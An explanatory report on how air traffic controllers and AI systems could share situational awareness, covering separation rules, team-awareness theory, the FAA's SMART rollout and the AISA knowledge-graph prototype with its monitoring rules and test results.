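# Sharing situational awareness between air traffic controllers and an AI system: concept, design and risks

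## What controllers do, and what situational awareness means

Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions that keep aircraft safely apart and moving towards their destinations. To do this, they keep track of where each aircraft is, what it is about to do, and which aircraft will come too close to each other. Human-factors researchers call this mental picture situational awareness. Controllers share parts of it with the colleague in the next seat, and several research projects, most of them European, are trying to let an AI system share it as well. Such a system would build its own description of the traffic, add some information about what the controller has noticed and intends to do, and use both to take over part of the monitoring. So far this work has been done only in simulators.

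### Sectors, clearances and separation

Most of the research concerns en-route control, which covers aircraft between airports, largely at cruising height. A control centre divides its airspace into blocks called sectors, each with one controller or a pair. The London Area Control Centre has 32 basic sectors (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). It merges and splits them to balance the workload, so 5 to 15 combined sectors are usually open. In a pair, the executive controller (many sources say "tactical") talks to the pilots. The planning controller looks further ahead and agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave.

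The executive controller works by issuing clearances. A clearance instructs or permits an aircraft to fly straight to a waypoint, turn to a heading, climb or descend, or change speed. The pilot reads it back so that the controller can catch a mishearing. Controllers give heights as flight levels, which are hundreds of feet measured against a standard air pressure that every crew sets on the altimeter. Flight level 350 is roughly 35,000 feet, and flight level 360 is 1,000 feet higher.

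Two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These figures come from the basic course of NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapted that course to examine software. Aircraft can cross directly above one another if 1,000 feet lie between them. A conflict exists only when a controller or a tool predicts that both distances will be below their minimums at the same time.

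Beyond the minimum, the course teaches trainees to issue clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. Suppose one aircraft must climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. The trainee first clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the crossing traffic and gives the rest of the climb later. If the radio fails in between, the aircraft stay separated. Clearing it to climb all the way and planning to turn it a minute or two later may work just as well on most days, but that depends on the controller remembering and the radio working. The safer method still assumes that pilots follow their clearances, so controllers also watch for aircraft that don't, such as one that climbs past its cleared level.

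When an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, responsibility for it passes to the next sector. The two sides agree a level, a transfer point and an estimated time (a "coordination"). The executive controller gets the aircraft to that level, then tells the pilot to change to the next sector's radio frequency. A failure in this process can affect other sectors. In one simulator test that Carvell and colleagues report, an aircraft missed its agreed exit level by so much that two other sectors above became involved.

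Controllers have a radar display, flight strips (paper or electronic records of each aircraft's details and clearances) and software that looks for conflicts. The short-term conflict alert is a safety net for when planning has already failed. This automatic alarm projects each aircraft's current movement forward and warns the controller about two minutes before separation may be lost. Carvell and colleagues note that current tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest how to resolve the conflicts.

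### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, gave situational awareness its first formal definition in 1988, and most later work uses her three levels. The first is perception of what is in the situation, the second is comprehension of what it means for the task, and the third is projection of what will happen next. All three describe a state of knowledge. Endsley uses a separate term, situation assessment, for the scanning, listening and thinking that produce it.

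A hypothetical pair of aircraft illustrates the levels. One flies north and the other east, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The first is 40 miles from the point where their routes cross and the second is 44 miles away, so they are now nearly 60 miles apart.

- **Perception:** the controller reads both labels on the radar display and sees that both aircraft are at flight level 350.
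- **Comprehension:** she puts this together with the two routes and understands that they cross, so that height will not keep these aircraft apart.
- **Projection:** she works out whether they will reach the crossing at about the same time, and when they will get too close.

The last step is a small piece of geometry. After *t* minutes the aircraft are 40 − 8*t* and 44 − 8*t* miles from the crossing point, and because the routes meet at a right angle the distance between them is

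√[(40 − 8*t*)² + (44 − 8*t*)²].

This distance falls below 5 miles after about 4.9 minutes and reaches its minimum, 2.8 miles, at 5.25 minutes. A controller judges by eye and experience that the gap will be small, without solving the equation, and acts. If she does not, the short-term conflict alert should go off when the aircraft are still about 27 miles apart. That leaves only two minutes to notice the alarm, find a solution, say it, hear it read back and wait for a large aircraft to turn.

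Projection is also the level most exposed to bad inputs. If a headwind slowed the eastbound aircraft by 40 knots, the pair would pass 5.4 miles apart and there would be no conflict. The controller rarely knows the wind that well. This is a good reason for the rule about clearances that stay safe without further action, because it means she doesn't have to rely on a forecast to keep aircraft separated.

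### How the picture fails

The first constraint is working memory, the small store in which people hold whatever they are using at the moment. Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs, more than anyone can keep in mind. Experienced controllers manage by recognising patterns: they know which flows cross where and at what levels, and check only the pairs that might matter. Under heavy load, they still forget things. A controller can read "350" on a label, answer three radio calls, and forget the number. Or she can remember the levels of two aircraft but forget one of their routes when a neighbouring sector telephones, so she never compares the routes and doesn't realise that they cross. Projection suffers most because it requires keeping positions, speeds and intentions in mind at once.

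The second is selective attention. People see well what they attend to and can miss an obvious change elsewhere. If a storm is forcing reroutes in the north of the sector, an aircraft in the south can leave its assigned level without the controller noticing, even though her screen shows its actual level. Attention can also be too narrow for comprehension, as when she checks each of the two aircraft against its own flight plan and finds both in order, without comparing them with each other. Projections also go out of date. A controller who judged five minutes ago that the aircraft would miss each other has to check again, and if something else holds her attention, she keeps relying on the old forecast.

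Controllers are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept what fits an existing belief. It comes partly from expertise, because the patterns that save memory also create expectations. A controller who has cleared an aircraft to flight level 330 may hear "330" when the pilot reads back "350". If an eastbound flight usually crosses at 330, she may assume it poses no conflict before she has properly read its label. Once she has decided that one aircraft will pass behind another, she may take the next few ambiguous radar updates as confirming this.

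Automation can also weaken situational awareness. A person who only supervises a machine has less reason to look, compare and predict, and people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. They drift "out of the loop", meaning they have supervised so passively that they cannot readily take over when the machine fails or returns the task to them. A controller in this position would face a conflict in a sector whose traffic she had not been following closely. Any plan to give monitoring to an AI has this problem, because controllers build their picture of the traffic in large part by monitoring it.

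Some critics think the concept is circular because investigators infer a loss of situational awareness from a wrong action, then use that loss to explain the action. This seems a fair complaint about accident reports. It has less force against an experiment that measures awareness separately, for instance by asking controllers about the traffic before anything has gone wrong, and then tests whether their answers predict their performance. Software meant to detect lapses in awareness needs the same kind of independent check.

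### Awareness in a team, and what the tools lack

Three terms extend the idea from one person to several.

**Team situational awareness** is the degree to which every team member has the awareness their role requires. A planning controller can be unaware of an aircraft's heading without lowering team situational awareness, as long as planning does not depend on that heading.

**Shared situational awareness** is the degree to which team members have the same understanding of the things that more than one of them needs to know. An aircraft's agreed exit level is one example, because the planning controller arranges it and the executive controller has to make sure the aircraft reaches it.

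**Distributed situational awareness** is the view that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines, whose members hold different but compatible parts. On this view, the strip that records a clearance and the controllers who read it each hold some of the system's awareness.

Researchers disagree about whether a team of people and AI needs shared or distributed awareness. Either way, awareness is currently lopsided between the people and the AI. An executive controller knows the traffic. She also knows that she is tired, that one aircraft is worrying her and that her colleague is on the telephone, and she has a fair idea of which tools are working properly and which tend to give false alarms. Her colleague has similar knowledge about her. If he sees her absorbed in one corner of the screen, he can ask whether she has seen the two aircraft at flight level 350, or keep quiet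 if she is already reaching for the microphone.

Conventional tools receive radar tracks, flight plans and any clearances the controller has entered, but no data on what she has looked at, understood or decided. The short-term conflict alert therefore sounds the same whether she is about to issue the turn that would resolve the conflict or has forgotten that the aircraft exist. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, says in its description of the AWARE project that controllers understand how the machines operate and where their limits lie, but the machines have no understanding of what the controllers are doing.

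To close the gap, the software needs a record of who has what information, as well as extra data. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funds much of this research, published an interview with a member of the earlier AISA project. The interviewee starts from the awareness that planning and tactical controllers already share. If a system joins them, the controller has to know what information it holds, and it needs a record of what information the controller has. The requirement that most interested the interviewee was that the system should also record what information it lacks, such as information that matters to the team's work but that it cannot access directly. Without such a record, the software would give no sign that it was missing something, whereas a human colleague can say "I haven't been following that one".

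### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The best-known AI in air traffic management does a different job. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, around Washington on 21 September 2026. The software combines about 200 data streams, including weather, schedules and traffic flow, to predict congestion and suggest better routes and departure times. Its users are traffic managers, who look after flows across the airspace as a whole. "This is not about automating air traffic control," the head of the company that builds it said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

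When the FAA launched SMART, it said that the system cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, that FAA staff review every recommendation, and that local managers can decline them, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a "planning layer" and leaves separation to controllers. It also promises better "situational awareness" and a "shared" picture, but that picture consists of schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions. It does not include what an individual controller has or has not noticed.

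*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November. By then SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights (fewer than four a day), saving an average of 10 minutes each, according to FAA figures in AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

Twenty-four House Democrats objected that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and asked what performance data justified it. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and that controllers keep authority over separation. Asked for the benchmarks behind the decision to expand, Bedford named none, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool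 Is Still in Validation*. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, was not satisfied with the assurance that SMART has no tactical function, and said that aviation unions were reporting the opposite. MeriTalk's account gives no instance of SMART separating aircraft. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported that the controllers' union had said in September that it could not comment on the system's effect on its members, because it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing it.

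Software that chooses clearances is further from use. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no operational system anywhere automates the controller's decisions. They considered the closest to be ARGOS, a prototype for the Maastricht centre of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents it as a step beyond current aids, which only detect conflicts. ARGOS relies more on hand-built heuristics than on recent AI techniques.

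Carvell and colleagues also put two experimental programs through NATS's trainee assessment, each in three half-hour simulator runs graded by human instructors. The better one, a rules-based program named Hawk, earned "Satisfactory" for controlling, planning and coordination in August 2025, but "Unsatisfactory" for safety. No aircraft lost separation, but Hawk failed on safety because the instructors counted one unsafe clearance and six occasions on which it had not *ensured* separation, as a trainee must. Hawk follows rules drawn up from interviews with experts, so its grades are little evidence of how a newer kind of AI might perform.

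Hawk also ran the sector by itself. Working alongside a controller, with some account of what that controller knows, is a separate problem that is also still at the simulation stage. Pepper and colleagues built a digital twin, a simulated copy of London's en-route airspace, in which people can control sectors next to one run by an AI program. This lets researchers study how the people and the program work together.

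## Deciding what the controller and the AI must each know

Before an AI can share a controller's awareness of the traffic, its designer has to write down what that awareness consists of. For each role, the designer lists the facts that the person or program needs, the conclusions to draw from those facts and the predictions to make. The designer then compares the lists and marks the items that appear on more than one.

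### Drawing up the lists

Such lists can come from a goal-directed task analysis. The analyst starts with the goals of the job, splits them into subgoals, and asks experienced controllers which questions they must answer to meet each one. The analyst then finds out what information would answer those questions, at all three levels of awareness. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, did this with eight American controllers working as instructors at the FAA's academy. They replayed one or two real incidents to prompt each controller's memory, then interviewed the controller for an hour and a half. In a second session of the same length, the controller corrected the draft. Experts tend to generalise when they describe their own work, so Endsley and Rodgers also compared the drafts with seven half-hour videotaped simulations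 before all eight controllers reviewed the result.

One branch of the analysis concerns aircraft that may not be following their clearances. The controller has to determine whether the aircraft is at its assigned altitude or heading for it, and whether it will get there fast enough. She needs to perceive the current altitude, the assigned altitude and the rate of climb or descent. From these she works out the size of the deviation and the time until the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. If it is deviating, she also has to determine why, whether the displayed altitude is right, and whether the deviation will cause a problem if it continues. To answer the last question, she needs the branch on separation, which lists current and projected distances.

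Endsley and Rodgers recorded what controllers would ideally like to know, whether or not any display could supply it. Their list is useful to someone designing an AI because it includes things no sensor measures, such as the pilot's intentions. It also includes how far the controller can rely on the data. But it treats "the controller" as one role, so a designer still has to divide the items between the executive and the planner. For European sectors, EUROCONTROL's *Integrated Task and Job Analysis of Air Traffic Controllers* (1999), which covers en-route controllers in five European centres, may be a closer starting point. Endsley and Rodgers also limited their final list to changing conditions in the outside world, so they left out things the controllers had mentioned about themselves, such as fatigue, some of which an AI teammate would need to know.

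Software can copy raw data easily, so a designer may be tempted to stop there. Figures on past errors suggest that this would miss much of the problem. Endsley and Rodgers cite a review of American operational errors, the cases in which controllers let aircraft get too close. In 14 percent of them, controllers had misidentified something on the radar display. In 47 percent they had used the displayed information inappropriately, which Endsley and Rodgers class as a failure of comprehension or projection. (Some cases fell into both groups.)

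### Finding what two roles have in common

Endsley, Hansman and Farley (1998), in *Shared Situation Awareness in the Flight Deck-ATC System*, compared the 1994 list with a similar one for airline pilots. The top-level goals were nearly the same, but the details differed. For example, both groups want to keep aircraft apart, but controllers check vertical and horizontal separation separately against fixed limits, while pilots seem to make a single judgement without a fixed limit. A pilot who receives a clearance wants to know how long he has to comply and how fast he must climb or turn to do so, but controllers rarely tell him the time available. Controllers often have poor information about the wind and what the aircraft can do, which they need to judge whether the pilot will be able to comply. Endsley and colleagues call this an "information gap". A controller and an AI could have one too.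 Both lists may include "detect conflicts", but the AI may have an exact miss distance while only the controller knows how she plans to increase it.

How much awareness two roles need to share also depends on who makes the decisions. Endsley and colleagues argue that when controllers gave instructions and pilots obeyed, the two had little need for a common picture of the traffic. The need is greatest when both can act on the same problem. Their example is TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board airliners, which led pilots to manoeuvre in ways that controllers did not expect. By the same reasoning, a controller needs to share less with a simple alarm than with an AI that can issue clearances.

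In a simulator, two pairs, each a pilot and a controller, also worked through three scenarios with shared weather and traffic displays and three without. Controllers showed awareness of half the weather problems without a weather display and all of them with one. The only two operational errors in the 12 runs happened without shared displays. With two pairs this is little more than a demonstration, and it is hardly surprising that people notice more weather when they can see it. It seems more interesting that the pairs negotiated slightly more over routes when they had the same information, so sharing it did not remove the need to talk.

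### The same picture, or compatible pictures

The dispute between shared and distributed awareness starts to matter once the designer has marked the common items. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) uses Endsley and Jones's definition of shared awareness, which covers only those items. Endsley's definition of *team* awareness, however, requires each member to know the facts they need, even if a colleague already knows them.

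In *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) summarise the human-factors researchers Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon's version of the distributed view. In this version, team members keep their differing pictures of the situation compatible by exchanging information that the receiver can interpret for their own task.

For example, an agreed exit level of 360 is a commitment to the neighbouring sector for the planner and a climb to complete before the boundary for the executive. Endsley and Jones would call the level a shared requirement, while Stanton and Salmon would look at the exchange that communicates it. Under either approach, the designer has to make sure that the executive receives the level.

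The design would depend on which account of team awareness the designer followed. A designer who followed Endsley and Jones would put the common items on displays that every member can see, then test the team by asking each member the same questions and comparing the answers. The National Academies' committee would also let members call up a colleague's view and filter it out when they don't need it. A designer who followed Stanton and Salmon could leave much of the AI's picture off the screen. This designer would map who has to tell whom what, and when, then test whether each message arrived and made sense to the recipient.

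The disagreement matters most for things that only the AI is watching. Suppose it checks every aircraft against its clearance and the executive has stopped doing so. On the distributed view, the team is aware of deviations as long as the AI detects them and alerts her in time. On Endsley's view, the team's awareness depends on whether the executive still needs to know about deviations herself. She arguably does, because controllers keep legal responsibility. If so, the team has some protection against silent software failures, but the executive keeps much of the work the AI was supposed to take over.

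Both views have a weakness in practice. Two members can have the same wrong picture, as when the executive enters the wrong level and the AI copies it. Compatibility is hard to check without a list of the items that have to agree. If the executive believes she cleared an aircraft to flight level 340 and the AI's record shows 350, their different roles don't explain the difference, and a designer can only catch it by comparing the same item in both pictures. It seems sensible to use Endsley's method to list the items and Stanton and Salmon's idea to decide when members should exchange them.

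The evidence is not enough to choose between them. The National Academies' committee cites several studies in which shared awareness predicted team performance, and notes that researchers can measure shared awareness objectively, but the models behind this work come from human teams. The committee leaves open how much awareness the members of a team that includes an AI need to share, and whether an AI performs any better when it has data on its operator's state.

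Gao and colleagues try to combine the two views. In their Agent Teaming Situation Awareness framework, the person and the AI each go through a cycle in which a mental model of the situation directs their actions, the actions change the world or gather information about it, and the results update the model. The team has a similar cycle, with "teaming understanding" in place of the mental model and "teaming control" in place of action. A "transactive part" passes items between the individual cycles and the team's.

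Gao and colleagues take compatible views and exchanges from Stanton and Salmon, but also want the team to reach a consensus about its members, its task and its ways of communicating, which restores much of the shared picture. The framework is a theoretical proposal and doesn't settle the dispute. One of its main claims is that performance will not suffer as long as the team maintains teaming understanding and teaming control. This is close to true by definition, because Gao and colleagues define teaming control as what the team achieves through its behaviour. They also criticise the National Academies for looking only at the human side, which seems unfair, since the committee wants both people and AI systems to have models of the task, their teammates and themselves.

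### A concept for the sector team

In *The Proposal of a Concept of Artificial Situational Awareness in ATC*, Radišić, Andraši and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to an en-route sector with an executive controller, a planning controller and an AI. They assume the three must together know the complete situation, including the state of the people and the systems, but no single member needs to know all of it. Each member knows the parts that suit its strengths, with as much overlap as safety requires. Members continually monitor one another's state, and tasks move between them as those states change. The AI would estimate the controllers' probable state by analysing the traffic.

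Radišić and colleagues list these monitoring tasks for the AI:

- watching incoming traffic and projecting where it will go
- finding and solving problems with aircraft that enter, cross or leave the sector, explaining the solutions on request, and warning of problems that remain
- exchanging information with aircraft and keeping a current record of what each one intends to do
- checking that aircraft follow their planned trajectories
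- identifying conflicts, detecting what the controller has done about them, and alerting her if it will not work
- finding opportunities to give aircraft a better service
- following bad weather and restricted airspace, and projecting how they will change

Some of these tasks involve more than monitoring. Solving an exit problem is a decision, and Radišić and colleagues cite research in which automation improved awareness more when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it did the analysis. The conflict task probably needs the most shared awareness, because the AI has to recognise that the controller turned one aircraft to keep it away from another.

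The concept borrows from both theories. Partial pictures fit the distributed view, but Radišić and colleagues also expect the AI to reach the same conclusions as the controllers because it shares their awareness. A footnote in SESAR JU's published interview about the AISA project, which Radišić coordinated, defines the awareness that a team can achieve as the overlap of its members' awareness. If *E*, *P* and *A* are what the executive, the planner and the AI are each aware of, this overlap is *E* ∩ *P* ∩ *A*. Under the 2020 assumptions, the team members are instead responsible for covering the situation between them, which is *E* ∪ *P* ∪ *A*. Giving the AI a weather feed that nobody else watches would enlarge what the team covers but leave the overlap unchanged, so a project has to choose which of the two it is trying to increase.

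There is also no method for deciding how large the overlap should be. Radišić and colleagues want it "to the extent that makes the operations safe and practicable", so the designer must work out which items to include. A requirements analysis can help, and CORDIS reports that AISA later analysed which monitoring tasks an AI could take over and what each would require.

The controller and the AI need more information in common if tasks can move between them at short notice. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues go further than Radišić and colleagues and propose treating the controller and the AI as one unit with fluid roles. If either may have to take over a task, both need the information for it or a quick way to get it. Pham and colleagues recognise that people who take back control need to re-establish their awareness first.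 So the more freely tasks move, the less the team gains by dividing up the information.

### What the members must know about each other

Team members can have a correct picture of the traffic and still fail because nobody is watching part of it. Endsley and Rodgers describe a near-collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had seen the possible conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped watching the pair and did not tell the controller who took over. One pilot avoided a collision at the last minute with a manoeuvre that injured 24 people. An AI could make such a gap more likely if the controller assumes the AI is watching a pair of aircraft and its designers assumed the controller would. When tasks move between team members during a shift, they need a current record of who is doing what, because the division of labour learned in training may no longer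 apply.

The controller and the AI also need to know who makes the final decision. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, note that people risk losing control over an AI when they call it a teammate. They want people to keep the final decision however capable the AI becomes.

The controller must also know the AI's limits. Svensson (2020), who studied teamwork through interviews, simulations and questionnaires with working controllers, calls this "boundary awareness", which covers what the automation can do, what it cannot do, and what would happen if it went beyond its limits. Controllers can learn some of this in training, but the limits also depend on present conditions. For example, a program that compares aircraft with their clearances needs controllers to enter those clearances. If the executive is busy and has not entered one, she needs to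 know that the program is checking only 14 of her 15 aircraft and that she must watch the fifteenth herself. To show her this, the AI must track its own performance and limitations. The National Academies' committee calls this "self-awareness", and adds that it does not mean consciousness.

The AI also needs to know what the controller intends to do. Otherwise, it cannot tell a conflict she has missed from one she is about to solve, and may interrupt her unnecessarily or suggest something that disrupts her plan. According to CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness*, the AWARE project aims to add the controller's goals and intent to the AI's situational awareness, based on where she looks and what she does at her workstation.

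Human colleagues pick up much of this from small cues. If an executive keeps stopping aircraft at intermediate levels when she could clear them for the whole climb, she may be overloaded, and a planner who notices can hold back a request. Svensson suggests that controllers and automation could use similar cues, based on the controller's patterns of work. Svensson's results indicate that keeping track of what teammates are doing is especially important in stressful situations. Controllers have the least attention to spare for it then, which is one reason to let the AI do more of it.

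### An example with two crossing aircraft

The northbound and eastbound aircraft from the previous section can show how the lists fit together. This time the northbound aircraft is cruising at flight level 350 and the eastbound one is climbing towards it at 1,500 feet a minute. The executive has cleared the eastbound aircraft to flight level 340, which would keep it 1,000 feet below the other. The pilot read back "350", and the executive missed the error. The eastbound aircraft climbs through 340 when the two are about 38 miles apart, three minutes before they come within 5 miles of each other.

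The radar does not show whether the pilot will level off or keep climbing. If he levels off at 350, as he now intends to, he gets there in 40 seconds and the aircraft later pass 2.8 miles apart at the same height. If he kept climbing, he would pass 360 after 80 seconds and regain 1,000 feet of separation well before the paths cross. The short-term conflict alert, which gives two minutes' warning, would go off about a minute after the aircraft left its cleared level. A member who notices the non-compliance at once therefore gains up to a minute.

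| | Executive | Planner | AI | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceive** | Both aircraft's actual levels; the clearance she gave; the readback | The climbing aircraft's actual level and agreed exit level | Both aircraft's levels, positions and speeds; the clearance she entered | Actual level of the climbing aircraft (all three); cleared level of 340 (executive and AI) |
| **Understand** | The aircraft has passed its cleared level and is less than 1,000 feet below the other | The executive has an urgent problem; the exit plan may change | The aircraft is non-compliant; the executive has or has not reacted | That the aircraft is non-compliant, and who is dealing with it (all three) |
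| **Project** | They will be too close in three minutes if it levels off at 350; what her next instruction will do | Whether the aircraft can still meet its exit level; which sector to call | Closest approach if it levels off or keeps climbing; whether her instruction will work | Time left and the instruction she chooses (executive and AI); any new exit level (executive and planner) |

Most of the cells differ, as they should. The planner can do his job without the closest distance. The executive's judgement that the aircraft will be "much too close in about three minutes" is compatible with the AI's figure of 2.8 miles, and she gains little by memorising it. But the cleared level has to be identical. If she said 340 but entered 350, the AI would treat the aircraft as compliant. If she said 350 by mistake and entered 340, the AI would report a deviation by a pilot who was following her instruction.

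The executive and the AI both have the cleared level as 340, but the pilot has it as 350. The AI can't detect this from the information in its column of the table until the aircraft climbs past 340. Endsley and Rodgers list a complete and correct readback among the things a controller must perceive, and 20 percent of the errors they cite involved readback problems. A designer could add the readback to the AI's column too. If the aircraft was at flight level 300 when the pilot read back "350", comparing the readback with the clearance would reveal the mistake 2 minutes and 40 seconds before the aircraft passed 340.

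## Building the AI's picture of the traffic

The European AISA project (2020 to 2022) wrote software to fill in the AI's side of such a table. The project grew out of the concept that Radišić and colleagues had proposed. Its prototype takes a snapshot of the traffic in one sector, stores it as a set of facts, adds predictions, and applies rules to find aircraft that need attention. The researchers ran the prototype on recordings of simulator sessions, never on live traffic.

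### From flight data to conclusions

The central part is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as objects and the relations between them. One fact might link a flight to the number 320 through the relation "current flight level". Another might link the same flight to the waypoint where it leaves the sector. Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues (2022), in *Creating an ATC knowledge graph in support of the artificial situational awareness*, describe how the prototype builds and uses the graph:

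1. A converter turns data on flights and airspace into facts of this kind, with a separate set for each snapshot.
2. Another program checks the facts against a template, which requires a flight level to be a number, for example.
3. Three machine-learning modules work from the same sources. One predicts each aircraft's path, one predicts how close pairs of aircraft will come, and one estimates how complex the traffic is.
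4. The predictions go into the graph beside the facts, along with a record of what data each module learned from and how well it performs.
5. A rule engine queries the graph and draws conclusions, for instance that an aircraft has passed its cleared level. The rules encode what controllers know about procedures in that airspace.
6. The system can then display the conclusions to the controller.

A control program calls these components repeatedly, according to Neumayr and Hartmann's *KG-Prolog Mapper*, one of the project's technical reports. Monitoring therefore means running the same queries on each new snapshot.

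Writing the template from scratch would have taken too long. Schrefl and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a viable knowledge graph needs "10,000 pairs of hands", and think even a tenth of that would be too many. Instead, they wrote a program that converts parts of two existing standards for exchanging aviation data, one for airspace and one for flights. These standards leave out much of what a controller uses. The team interviewed controllers and watched them work, found gaps in tactical procedures, agreements between sectors, aircraft performance and sector capacity, and added terms where the tasks required them.

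The template catches only some errors. It would reject a flight level typed as text but accept any wrong level that is a valid number.

Most of the data came from 20 controllers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider. They worked a sector they knew well on a EUROCONTROL simulator that was new to them. This produced 76 usable exercises, which the team divided into snapshots 5 to 60 seconds apart, closer together when something interesting was happening. That saves effort in research, but a live system could not predict when more frequent snapshots would be needed.

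### Why the project combined rules with learned predictions

Neural networks learn from examples, but it is hard to find out how they arrive at an answer. Hand-written rules are easy to inspect, but they don't learn. Schrefl and colleagues hoped that a hybrid would reduce both problems. In their design, sensors supply perception, the graph supplies comprehension, and the learned modules supply projection. (The division isn't strict, because some of the rules also project.)

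The hybrid makes only part of the reasoning visible. If the system warns of a conflict, the controller can find out that a rule fired because the predicted distance was under 5 miles, but not why the module predicted that distance.

One of AISA's stated aims was to explore how far software could deduce that a learned estimate is false, according to *AISA*, DKE's project page at the University of Linz. *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, by Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues, describes checks on the conflict module's inputs and outputs. For the inputs, the system compares the current data with the data the module learned from and reports how far each value is from the training average. If most of the training aircraft flew at about 450 knots, a turboprop at 280 knots would stand out, and the report would show that the module was dealing with unfamiliar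 traffic.

The system applies a sanity check and some simple calculations to the module's output. If the module predicted that two aircraft flying directly away from each other would soon be 3 miles apart, their positions and headings in the graph would contradict the prediction. In CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, Radišić describes a similar case in which an automated tool reports a conflict but the graph shows that there may not be one.

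These checks are probably better at catching gross errors than subtle ones. A prediction can be right even when the input is unusual, and wrong when it is familiar. Simple geometry also can't settle whether two aircraft will pass 4.5 or 5.5 miles apart, because that depends on the wind and on what the pilots do, which is why the module is needed.

### Three monitoring rules

Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*, set out the logic of nine monitoring rules. One checks whether an aircraft will reach its agreed exit level in time. It divides the height still to climb by the time left:

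required rate of climb = (exit level − current level) ÷ (distance to exit point ÷ speed)

Suppose an aircraft at flight level 320 must leave the sector at 360, which is 4,000 feet higher. The exit point is 40 nautical miles away. At 480 knots the aircraft will get there in 5 minutes, so it needs to climb at 800 feet a minute. If it is climbing at 600, it will gain only 3,000 feet and arrive 1,000 feet too low. Under the rule, the system flags the aircraft because 600 is less than 800. The shortfall equals the whole vertical separation minimum, and the next sector may have other traffic at flight level 350.

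A controller who wanted to know why the system had flagged the aircraft could compare the two rates herself. But the rule assumes the aircraft will keep its present speed and rate of climb, and jets usually climb more slowly as they get higher. One that is climbing at 900 feet a minute now but averages 750 over the 5 minutes will pass the test and still arrive 250 feet low. The rule can also flag an aircraft too early. An aircraft in level flight has a climb rate of zero, so it fails the test even if the controller plans to clear it to climb in a minute, when 1,000 feet a minute would be enough.

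The handover rule calculates how long an aircraft will take to reach the sector boundary. When the time falls below two minutes, or 16 miles at 480 knots, the system reports that the aircraft is due for transfer. It also checks whether the aircraft has met its exit conditions.

Another rule reports a "flight level bust" when an aircraft passes its cleared level. The system needs this rule as well as the one that checks whether an aircraft is climbing towards its cleared level. As Samardžić and colleagues describe it, the climbing rule requires that the aircraft is not at its cleared level, is higher than in the previous snapshot, and has a non-zero vertical rate. The eastbound aircraft in the previous section's example would still meet all three conditions after climbing past 340.

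### What the prototype achieved

AISA automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks its designers had chosen, or about 81 percent, according to CORDIS. (Schrefl and colleagues give the total as 58.) The tasks vary a lot in difficulty, so this doesn't mean the system could do 81 percent of a controller's monitoring. Some tasks only check that an aircraft is keeping its level, speed or heading. Samardžić and colleagues left those out when they compared the system with the controllers, partly because those tasks kept producing the same output.

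In the 20 exercises analysed, the only errors counted against the system came from the conflict module. The lack of other errors is not very impressive, because most of the other rules compare values that the simulator records exactly and should be right nearly every time. Real radar, late entries and wind would be a harder test.

Samardžić and colleagues found that the conflict module missed 10 of 78 conflicts, or 13 percent. CORDIS gives the module's accuracy as 70 percent. The first figure covers only missed conflicts, so false alarms could explain the difference, or the two figures may come from different test data.

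An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without separate rates for missed conflicts and false alarms. A sector with 15 aircraft has 105 pairs of aircraft. If two of those pairs were in conflict, a program that never predicted a conflict would be right about the other 103, an accuracy of 98 percent, but it would be useless. A program that was right about 70 percent of all pairs would be wrong about more than 30 of them, which no controller would accept, so the 70 percent presumably refers to a smaller set of cases. Either way, the module was the weakest part of the system and had one of the most important jobs. CORDIS also reports that the team only partially integrated the learned modules into the system.

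According to CORDIS, the system needed about 5 seconds to process one snapshot, similar to the time between updates on a controller's display. Schrefl and colleagues had reported slower times on an ordinary laptop. In one 23-minute exercise, the processing time rose from under 3 seconds at the start to as much as 24 seconds near the end as more aircraft entered the sector, with a median of about 12 seconds. The researchers expected more powerful hardware to reduce these times.

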